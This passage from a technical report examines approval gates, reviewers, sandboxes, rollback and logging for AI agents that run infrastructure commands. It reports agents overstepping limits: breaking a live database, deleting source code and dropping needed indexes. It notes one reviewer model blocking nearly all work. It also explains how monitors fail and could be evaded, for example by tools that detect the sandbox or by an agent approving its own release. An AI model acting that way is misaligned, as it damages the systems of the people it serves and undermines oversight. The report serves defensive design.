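| CARE, which scores the command's text | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Three safety models | 16.0–18.8% | 44.7–53.1% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which shows effects afterward | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | – |
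| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CAPER had the lowest harm rate on SABER, at 6.7% compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the six other systems. The 6.7% figure was calculated after CAPER's designers corrected what they considered false alarms in SABER's scoring. With the original scoring, CAPER's rate is 9.0%, still the lowest. On the hidden-tool tasks, CAPER's rate was 7.8%, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the other systems.

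In the auto mode test, both the agent and the reviewer ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so the result doesn't describe the product as Anthropic sells it. The comparison with CAPER is still fair because CAPER used the same reviewer model. When CAPER took the place of Claude Code's built-in reviewer, the harm rate on SABER fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On the hidden-tool tasks, it dropped to 6.9%, compared with 62.7% for the built-in reviewer.

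The report of observed effects helped most by reducing false blocks. CAPER's reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins with the report and 61.8% without it. Without the report, the reviewer couldn't find out what a tool did and erred toward blocking, yet it still allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers also tried having a model predict the tool's effects from its code. This cut harm to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every one with a compiled program.

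A good report didn't make up for a poor reviewer. With a weaker model as reviewer, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The strong reviewer did better without the conversation, and harm fell to 1.0% when it had only the command and the report. No user in these tasks wanted the damaged file deleted, so the conversation could only mislead the reviewer. But when a user has asked for old logs to be deleted, the reviewer needs to see the request to tell an intended deletion from an accident.

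One of the safety models seems to have been worse than no check. Harm occurred in 94.1% of the hidden-tool tasks with that model, compared with 71.6% without a check. The model blocked 39% of all commands but stopped the harmful one in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. It may have kept the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

The agent safely completed fewer of SABER's tasks with CAPER (48.6%) than with no check (57.4%). CAPER blocked at least one command in 79% of those tasks, but SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the blocks were necessary. The 1.0% false-block rate comes only from small projects where the harmless tool did exactly what its name suggested. The delay was modest. The median review took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to each allowed command.

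### Why showing the effects afterward worked less well

YoloFS, a filesystem introduced in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, records much of the same information but relies on the agent to act on it. It holds the agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent gets a summary of the changed files and can return to an earlier snapshot. In the designers' own test, Claude Code undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In one of the other three, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code noted the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.

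The CAPER comparison showed the same weakness on a larger scale. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. An agent that has chosen a command to finish its task is a poor judge of the result, and a separate reviewer did much better with similar information. Undoing the changes also often meant abandoning the task. The agent safely completed 22.5% of the dangerous tasks with YoloFS, compared with 60.8% with CAPER, which reverses one command and explains why.

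Rolling back files also can't undo a password leak. *Shall We Approve?* gives this as the reason YoloFS did worse on SABER than no check (21.2% against 19.7%). Leaked passwords can explain why YoloFS didn't help, but not why it would make things worse, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS because it leaves out the last step, in which the user reviews the staged changes and can reject them. It also seems to leave out the prompts that YoloFS shows before an agent reads sensitive files. But a company that relies on the last review again depends on people's attention, although a list of changed files is easier to judge than a command.

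### Commands that reach beyond the sandbox

CAPER can't test the deletion of `shop_replica` in advance. With the network off, `db delete shop_replica` would fail, and the report would show an attempted connection to the cloud provider but not that customers were using the database. With the network on, the command would delete the replica before the reviewer had made a decision.

The snapshot covers only the container's files. *Shall We Approve?* suggests sending outgoing requests to a stand-in server that records them and returns dummy answers, which would at least show the reviewer what the command tried to send. CAPER also observes only one run. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, or wait a day before doing damage. Neither test included an attacker who tried this.

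Operations commands therefore need a rehearsal on something that resembles the target system.

### Rehearsing database changes on a copy

A valid database command can still cause an outage. In the database program Postgres, adding a rule to a table usually locks the table while Postgres checks every row. If a slow report is already using the table, the command waits for the report to finish, and every new query on the table waits behind the command. The same command may finish immediately on an idle test copy.

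PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests models on live pairs of Postgres servers under load, with a primary that accepts changes and a standby that keeps a copy. Claude Fable 5.2, acting alone, tied for the top score, but in all five runs of one task it violated an unstated limit that the change must not require a restart. In three of those runs, it broke the live primary. The other two stopped in rehearsal, but only because the change tripped a threshold that the model itself had set. Yang and colleagues had likewise found that most out-of-scope actions broke rules that nobody had told the agent about. Even a highly capable model can't follow a limit it doesn't know about, and asking it to be careful doesn't tell it what the limit is.

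PostgresAI proposes dividing the work among three roles:

- The Analyst, a model, investigates the problem, writes a change request and rehearses it on a copy of the database. It can't write to production.
- The Auditor, a separate model, reads the request along with measurements from the copy. It can approve the request, reject it or send it back.
- The Actor, a fixed program with no model in it, is the only route by which a change can reach production. It runs every step on the copy and applies only approved steps.

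This is separation of duties, enforced by access rights. An attacker who took over the Analyst could still only write a request. The Actor also stops some bad changes without a model's judgment, because a broken query or a long lock shows up in the rehearsal.

PostgresAI replayed the changes that models had made to primary servers and found that the rehearsal and the Auditor together would have stopped 12 of 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of 378 others. The company calls the replay "retrospective and in-sample", so the designers of the checks already knew the outcomes, and the checks could easily do worse on new cases. Even without that problem, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 99%, because there were only 13 harmful changes. The 378 others include some that nobody had classified as safe, so the 99.7% approval rate doesn't measure exactly how often the checks block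 safe changes. PostgresAI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells rehearsals of database changes on full copies of customers' data.

Tests on a copy can mislead. Grok 4.7 dropped indexes (structures that speed up searches) because the primary server had no record of using them, but a second server relied on them for its queries. GLM-5.3, as Auditor, approved a change that had run quickly on a small table but would have locked a large one for much longer. Deleting a 128-row table takes milliseconds, while deleting one of more than five terabytes can stall the standby. Test results also have to be steady enough to interpret. Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted to noisy measurements and blocked almost everything.

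A rehearsal report should give the copy's size and load next to the production figures. A result such as "finished in 40 milliseconds" is reassuring only if the production table is about as large and busy as the copy.

When a full copy would be too slow or expensive, a company can use a simulation. GuardedAct, the repair system by Cai and colleagues, builds a simple stand-in for each service, replays the last five minutes of measurements through them and calculates how a repair's effects would spread. This takes about eight seconds. Simulation helped GuardedAct damage fewer healthy services than unchecked repairs did, but more than half of the reduction came from limiting the model to five types of repair. The simulation also includes only the connections on its map of services, so a repair that breaks an unmapped connection looks safe.

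### Dry runs of infrastructure changes

A dry run calculates what a command would change without making the changes. Terraform, for example, sets up cloud systems from configuration files. Its `plan` command compares those files with the existing systems and lists everything it would create, alter or destroy. A company can save the plan, have a rule engine or a person approve it, and then apply exactly that plan. A reviewer might not be able to tell from an opaque script that one short command would delete twenty databases, but the plan lists all twenty. A rule can then deny any plan that destroys a production database.

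Similarly, `make -n` prints the commands in a Makefile without running them. In the opening example, it would have shown that "clean" deletes the source code. But if the Makefile calls a compiled program, the printout shows only the program's name.

A dry run lists changes but not their consequences. The plan for deleting `shop_replica` contains only the line "destroy", whether the database has 212 open connections or none. The plan also becomes outdated if someone changes the system before the company applies it. A script's own dry-run option is only as reliable as its code. If an agent writes `cleanup.py` with a mistake in the dry-run code, the preview may list two databases while the real run deletes three.

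*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in system operations, notes that studies have shown that model-written repair scripts are correct, but have not shown that they are safe in production.

### Applying a change a little at a time

A canary release works for operations commands as well as patches. If a company first applies a new setting to one server out of fifty, a mistake affects only that server instead of all fifty, as long as it can't damage anything the servers share.

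A company can test the rule that triggers a rollback before relying on it in production. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives a made-up example with 40 trial rollouts of a change to network access rules, half of them with a planted fault. If the trigger fires in 18 of the 20 faulty trials and 2 of the 20 healthy ones, it catches 90% of the faults and undoes 10% of the good changes. The overall rollback rate of 50% doesn't show how well the trigger works, because better detection and more faulty changes would both raise it.

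A small canary needs time to receive enough requests to reveal a fault. If a change breaks one request in 1,000 and nothing else fails, the canary needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of at least one failure. If one request in 1,000 already fails for other reasons and the change doubles that rate, the canary needs about 16,000 requests for a trigger that catches the fault 95% of the time and undoes a healthy change 5% of the time. A server with ten requests a second receives that many in under half an hour, but an internal tool with 500 requests a day would take about a month.

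A company can't delete a database gradually, but it can put a reversible step before the deletion. The agent could first block all connections to the old database copies, wait for complaints, and delete the copies only if nobody objects. If `shop_replica` was still in use, restoring its connections would take seconds. The waiting period has to be longer than the longest gap between uses. In a week, the company would learn that customers depend on `shop_replica`, but not that the accountants open `shop_copy_2023` once a quarter.

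### Agents that undo their own failed repairs

Rollback matters most during an outage, when an agent often misjudges the cause at first and may have to try several repairs before one works. In *SREGym* (2026), a test with live simulated systems, repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% after a wrong one, depending on the agent. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to a known fix without finding the cause, while others noticed that the problem persisted and tried again. Trying again is dangerous if each failed repair leaves the system in a worse state.

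*STRATUS* (Chen, 2025) uses a rule called transactional no-regression. If a repair fails, the system returns to its last safe state before the agent tries another, so the effects of failed attempts don't accumulate. On two benchmarks, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. It also has separate agents for detection, diagnosis and repair (*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, 2026), so the comparison doesn't show how much the undo rule contributed.

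*AOI* (2026) criticizes STRATUS for coupling reasoning too tightly with execution, and divides access rights among three components. One observes but can't run commands, another runs tests but can't change anything, and a third can make changes, but only with commands on a strict list. The two designs are compatible, since rollback can limit how long any damage lasts if the permitted commands still cause some, and a narrow list reduces how much they can cause.

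An undo rule also depends on noticing that a repair has failed. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, gives an example in its guide *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*. An engineer approves clearing a stale price cache, and the workflow then searches the last five minutes of logs for the original error. This check is needed because a command can finish without an error message while customers still can't check out.

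The rollback itself can fail. In tests by Cai and colleagues, it failed 45% of the time when the model's repairs had run unchecked and 10% of the time with GuardedAct, which considers whether a repair is easy to reverse before allowing it.

### What rollback doesn't bring back

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 publicly reported cases in which someone had used an agent system's recovery feature on real work. The feature fully restored the work in 19 cases, partly restored it in 54 and failed to restore any of it in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10. Rollback fully restored the work in 1 of 15 cases. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. In another case, the tool Kilo Code reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents.

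Most of the cases come from public bug reports, which people rarely file when undo works, so these figures aren't failure rates. They do show that rollback tends to break at the boundary between the agent's changes and everyone else's. Activity logs did better than rollback, with full recovery in 7 of 25 cases and no outright failures, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it by hand. A company should keep such logs where the agent can't delete them.

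Restoring a database from a backup also erases the good data written since that backup, so the longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more good data is lost. If an agent damages the orders database at 14:05 and somebody notices at 15:00, restoring the 14:05 backup erases 55 minutes of customers' orders.

Once a payment or an email has gone out, the company can only offset it with a second action, such as a refund or a correction, which engineers call compensation. *Atomix*, by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, describes a system that holds back effects until it is safe to release them and compensates for those that have already gone out. Holding back is better where possible, since an unsent email needs no correction. Hapuarachchi surveyed 38 working systems and found none that compensated for agents' outside actions; only research prototypes did.

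An agent may also repeat a payment because the confirmation of the first one got lost. *UndoBench* (2026) found severe duplication of this kind, mainly in small models. It also found that skill at a task and skill at recovering from a fault are separate abilities, so a company shouldn't assume that an agent with the first also has the second.

Rollback can undo a security check. Suppose a scanner approves the new version of a file and someone then restores the old version. If the approval record survives, the old version is treated as approved even though nobody scanned it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists this as one of five ways a legitimate rollback can break security. After any rollback, the harness should cancel earlier approvals and repeat the checks.

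Some losses can't be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects reports of agents damaging files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial), and another 29% took substantial effort to recover from. Some leaks are also permanent, since a company can replace a leaked password but can't make a customer's medical record private again. Actions that risk such losses need a check that can block them before they run.

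Being able to undo a command may also make people less careful. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that users have less reason to watch their agents if someone else bears the cost of reversing mistakes. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. A company can reduce the risk by counting a backup as a safeguard only after it has restored the backup to a separate server in a drill and recorded how long the restore took and how much data was missing.

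## Running approval gates in a company

Suppose a third of the purchases at an online shop start to fail at 2 a.m. An alert starts an agent, which can read logs and measurements without approval. It finds that one of the shop's twelve checkout workers (identical copies of the program that takes orders) has frozen and the others keep running out of database connections. The agent proposes to restart the frozen worker, raise each worker's limit from 20 connections to 50, and fail over the orders database to its standby, `shop_replica`, which would then become the main database.

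### What runs at once and what waits

| Proposed action | What could go wrong | Result | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart worker 7 | Very little, since the other eleven keep taking orders | Runs at once | The checkout team, which approved the rule beforehand | – |
| Raise the connection limit on all workers | Easy to reverse, but could overload the database | Waits | On-call engineer | Goes to a backup engineer after 5 minutes; denied after 15 |
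| Fail over to `shop_replica` | The standby is 40 seconds behind, so the shop would lose recent orders | Waits | On-call engineer and database owner together | Duty manager gets a call after 5 minutes; denied after 15 |

The company made these decisions before the outage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint advice with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. It suggests a human checkpoint where an error would have serious consequences, such as a system reset. The company's rule allows restarts of one worker at a time, at most two an hour, because restarting all twelve would be much more disruptive than restarting one.

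The restart helps only a little. At 02:03 the agent requests approval for the new connection limit and the failover, but the on-call engineer is asleep. At 02:08 the harness contacts the backup engineer, who notices that twelve workers with 50 connections each could open 600, while the database accepts only 500. The engineer lowers the limit to 35 per worker and approves it for one worker. The errors on that worker stop, and the engineer approves the change for the other eleven. The failover request expires unanswered. The failover would have lost 40 seconds of orders without fixing anything, because the workers' own limit was causing the errors.

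An approver who can only approve or refuse has to reject a proposal that is mostly correct. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, suggests letting people edit a plan before they approve it. The harness then has to check the edited version against the rules again.

Vendors disagree about what to do when nobody answers an approval request. AWS, writing about changes to agents, suggests approving low-risk changes automatically and sending riskier ones to a backup approver. Elastic opposes ever treating silence as approval. The approval step in its own product waits indefinitely unless the company sets a time limit. For commands during an outage, which AWS's advice doesn't cover, Elastic's position makes more sense, because if an action is safe enough to run when nobody answers, the company may as well allow it without asking.

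### Emergency overrides

Now suppose the main database really is failing and its owner doesn't answer. The shop normally takes 30 orders a minute and is losing 10 of those each minute, so a 15-minute wait would lose about 150 orders. The failover would lose about 13 orders that customers have already placed. Without an official way to skip the missing approval, the engineer will probably find an administrator password and do the failover outside the harness, without passing its gates or appearing in its log. AWS warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies.

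A reasonable override replaces only the missing approver. The engineer requests it and gives a reason, and the duty manager grants it. The agent can neither request nor grant an override. The manager may know nothing about databases but can confirm that the emergency is real and the owner is unreachable. The harness then issues a credential that only permits failing over this one database and expires after 15 minutes. It also notifies the security team and the absent owner. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend issuing credentials for any high-impact action only at the moment they are needed.

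Rules that protect security settings, backups and logs should have no override, because shortcuts around them look most reasonable during an outage. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximize uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

Someone who neither requested nor granted the override should review it on the next working day. The reviewer checks whether the emergency was real, what else the credential was used for, and why the normal route failed. If the database owner has missed three night calls, the company needs a second owner. Frequent overrides suggest that a gate is too slow or that its rules are wrong. AWS advises testing rollback every quarter, and the same drill can include an override.

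### Who writes the rules and who may approve

A training guide from Anthropic divides the work among several people. Engineering leaders work with change-management and compliance staff to list the approvals that must stay in place. A platform engineer turns each one into a script that allows an action, asks for approval or blocks it. An administrator manages the settings for gates that no team may remove.

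In the guide's example, releases to the development environment run without approval, and releases to staging usually need approval from the person running the session. A production release needs a change ticket that a release manager has approved for that exact version. The ticket lets the company require approval from someone other than the person running the session. This works only if the agent can't write to the ticket system, since otherwise the agent could approve its own release.

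Separation of duties also applies to the rules, so whoever writes a rule shouldn't approve it. AWS recommends requiring the same approvals for changing guardrails or switching to a new model as for increasing an agent's autonomy.

In the 2 a.m. case, an alert started the agent, so the engineer who approves the new limit had no part in proposing it. If that engineer had told the agent to raise the limit, someone else should approve or reject the change. Approvers also need to understand what they approve. IMDA notes that people who build software by prompting may lack the expertise to review the result.

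Individual engineers shouldn't be able to switch off central settings, because someone trying to fix a failing service at 2 a.m. has a strong motive to do so and little time to think it over. In Claude Code, an engineer can add one line to a local file to disable a gate defined in a project's settings, but not one defined in centrally managed settings. OpenAI (2026) also uses requirements that its staff can't override, though it varies them by team and environment.

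Managed settings also have gaps. Anthropic warns that settings sent from its admin console don't apply when Claude Code reaches the model through another company's cloud, and that engineers can get around them on devices their employer doesn't manage. If the console sets even one policy, Claude Code by default ignores most of any policy file on the machine and gives no warning. A company should therefore test its settings by trying a forbidden action from an ordinary engineer's laptop. It should also have the production system check the ticket itself, as Anthropic recommends.

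### What the log must hold

An investigator needs to find out what the agent proposed, what the approver knew, and what then happened. For the connection limit, the log could read:

```
02:00:41  START     Alert: 33% of checkouts failing. No human request.
02:03:10  PROPOSAL  Connection limit 20 -> 50, checkout workers 1-12
          RULE      production-config, version 41: ASK
          FACTS     Workers may open 240 now. Database accepts 500.
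02:03:12  REQUEST   Sent to on-call engineer. Not opened.
02:08:12  REQUEST   Sent to backup engineer. Opened 02:08:50.
02:09:40  DECISION  Backup engineer: 35 instead of 50, worker 3 only.
02:09:41  RUN       Limit set to 35 on worker 3. Success.
02:14:41  CHECK     No connection errors on worker 3 for 5 minutes.
```

The rule's version and the facts matter because either may have changed by the time anyone investigates. Here, the facts also show a weakness in the rule. The engine had both numbers it needed to calculate the total of 600 connections and reject it, but an engineer who had just woken up had to do the arithmetic. A full record would also contain the model's version, the credential, and a copy of the request as the approver saw it.

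Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but not what the user asked for. OpenAI therefore records prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections from Codex. When an alert comes in, an AI system reads these records and helps the security team tell expected behavior and harmless mistakes from real incidents.

The log should also include refusals. Versions of Claude Code released before mid-November 2026 leave no record when a centrally managed gate refuses a direct tool call, so an investigator could miss an agent's repeated attempts at a forbidden release. The agent's written reasoning is worth keeping, but IMDA cautions that it may not faithfully explain the action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them.

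### Measuring whether a gate works

A high approval rate does not by itself show how carefully an approver reviews requests. If two approvers each receive 1,000 requests, including one harmful one, and each refuse 21, both have an approval rate of 97.9%. The first might read every request and refuse the harmful one along with 20 harmless ones that looked doubtful. The second might refuse 21 at random, with about a 2% chance of stopping the harmful one.

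IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean they approve without reading. The rate may also be low because the agent rarely makes mistakes. If staff know that managers watch this number, they can raise it by refusing harmless requests. IMDA also suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, but such an approver could be the only one who reads the requests.

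Time to decision is more informative when the company measures it in two parts. The time before someone opens a request shows whether approvers are available, and the time from opening to deciding shows whether the approver had time to read it. The backup engineer took 38 seconds to open the request and another 50 to decide. It would be alarming if someone approved a failover two seconds after opening the request.

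Planted test cases measure the miss rate directly. A rule engine needs only one run of the whole set after each rule change. People and AI reviewers are less consistent, so they need many cases. If a gate catches all 60 harmful cases in a test, its miss rate on similar cases is probably below 5%. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. The set should also include harmless requests to measure false blocks. It can only test for dangers that somebody thought of.

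Harm that comes to light later can reveal bad actions that got through the gate unnoticed. For each incident, the company should establish whether a rule allowed the action, a person approved it, or somebody used an override. Anthropic suggests comparing the number of gate violations that reach production before and after a gate is introduced. The company should also compare the number of violations per agent action. If violations rise from 4 to 6 while agent actions rise from 10,000 to 30,000, the rate has halved. The most recent months will look better than they are, because some of their harm hasn't surfaced yet.

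The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise prioritizing reviews of cases where a guardrail triggered or a person refused an action. These cases show what agents attempt, but they leave out actions the gate should have stopped and didn't, so a company also needs to review a random sample of the actions the gate allowed.

### What record justifies loosening a gate

Elastic describes four stages of autonomy. The system first gathers evidence, then recommends actions, then acts with approval, and finally acts alone on one proven type of incident. Elastic warns against removing the approval step after a few successes and lists what to measure before removing it, including edits, refusals, rollbacks and whether the service improved.

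Edits that engineers make before approving a request are easy to overlook. If engineers approved all 300 requests to change a connection limit but corrected the number in 12 of them, the agent was wrong 4% of the time, and without the gate all 12 wrong numbers would have reached production.

The record also has to be longer when a mistake could cost more. After 300 restarts that needed no edits and did no harm, the chance that a restart does harm is probably below 1%. If a bad restart costs $200, the average loss is at most $2, which doesn't justify a $5 human check. The same record wouldn't be enough for failovers if a wrong one costs $100,000, because a 1% risk would mean an average loss of $1,000. A company that fails over twice a year would also need 150 years to collect 300 examples. Loosening a gate because of its record therefore makes sense mainly for frequent actions where mistakes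 cost little.

The written decision should define the class narrowly, such as "restart one checkout worker when at least ten others are healthy". It should name the model whose track record supports the decision, because that record doesn't cover a new model, and it should have an expiry date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend withdrawing autonomy after failures. After one harmful restart, the company should require approval again until someone has explained the cause.

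### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These companies must also retain the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months.

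None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date as December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and August 2, 2028, for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

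Even after those dates, Article 14 will rarely apply to an agent that manages a company's own IT. The closest entry in Annex III covers safety components in critical infrastructure, which includes cloud services, data centers and the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this entry to cases where a member state has designated the operator as critical and the AI directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data center qualifies. AI that manages trouble tickets, optimizes a network or is used solely for cybersecurity doesn't. The shop's agent meets neither condition.

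An agent that adjusts the cooling in a designated data center is harder to classify. Its purpose may be to save electricity, but the amended Act also counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The draft guidelines date from May, two months before that amendment, and aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

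Annex III also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers. A tool that uses AI to score approvers could therefore be high-risk even though the agent they supervise isn't.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act already applies to ordinary IT departments. It requires companies that use AI to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it, which presumably includes people who approve an agent's actions. The July amendment makes clear that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

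Laws that don't mention agents can be stricter. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems, whoever proposes them. In the US, NIST's change-control requirement is mandatory for all but the lowest-impact federal systems.

### What official guidance recommends

The joint advice that CISA (2026) and its five partner agencies released in May is not legally binding. It suggests human checkpoints for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. It also recommends separating the roles of coordinating, reading and acting among different agents, and barring agents from changing their own privileges.

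The agencies recommend approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when they are high. Agents running on the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so three approvals from them may be little more reliable than one. The agencies also advise companies to prioritize reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until security practices mature. Under that advice, the shop should keep its failover gate even if it sometimes loses orders while waiting for approval.

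Singapore's framework is voluntary too. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, such as an agent accessing a database outside its task. It recommends denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable or no policy covers a new kind of action. It also suggests showing approvers a confidence score, but this advice is doubtful because agents' confidence was a poor guide to whether their patches worked.

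The framework's case studies show that companies apply it differently. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, describes an agent that is completely blocked from severe, hard-to-reverse actions such as changing permissions. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Approval for edits lasts for one session, but approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command, unless a later version looks suspicious. Permanent approval may be acceptable for fetching documentation on a developer's own machine but would be a poor rule for a database failover.
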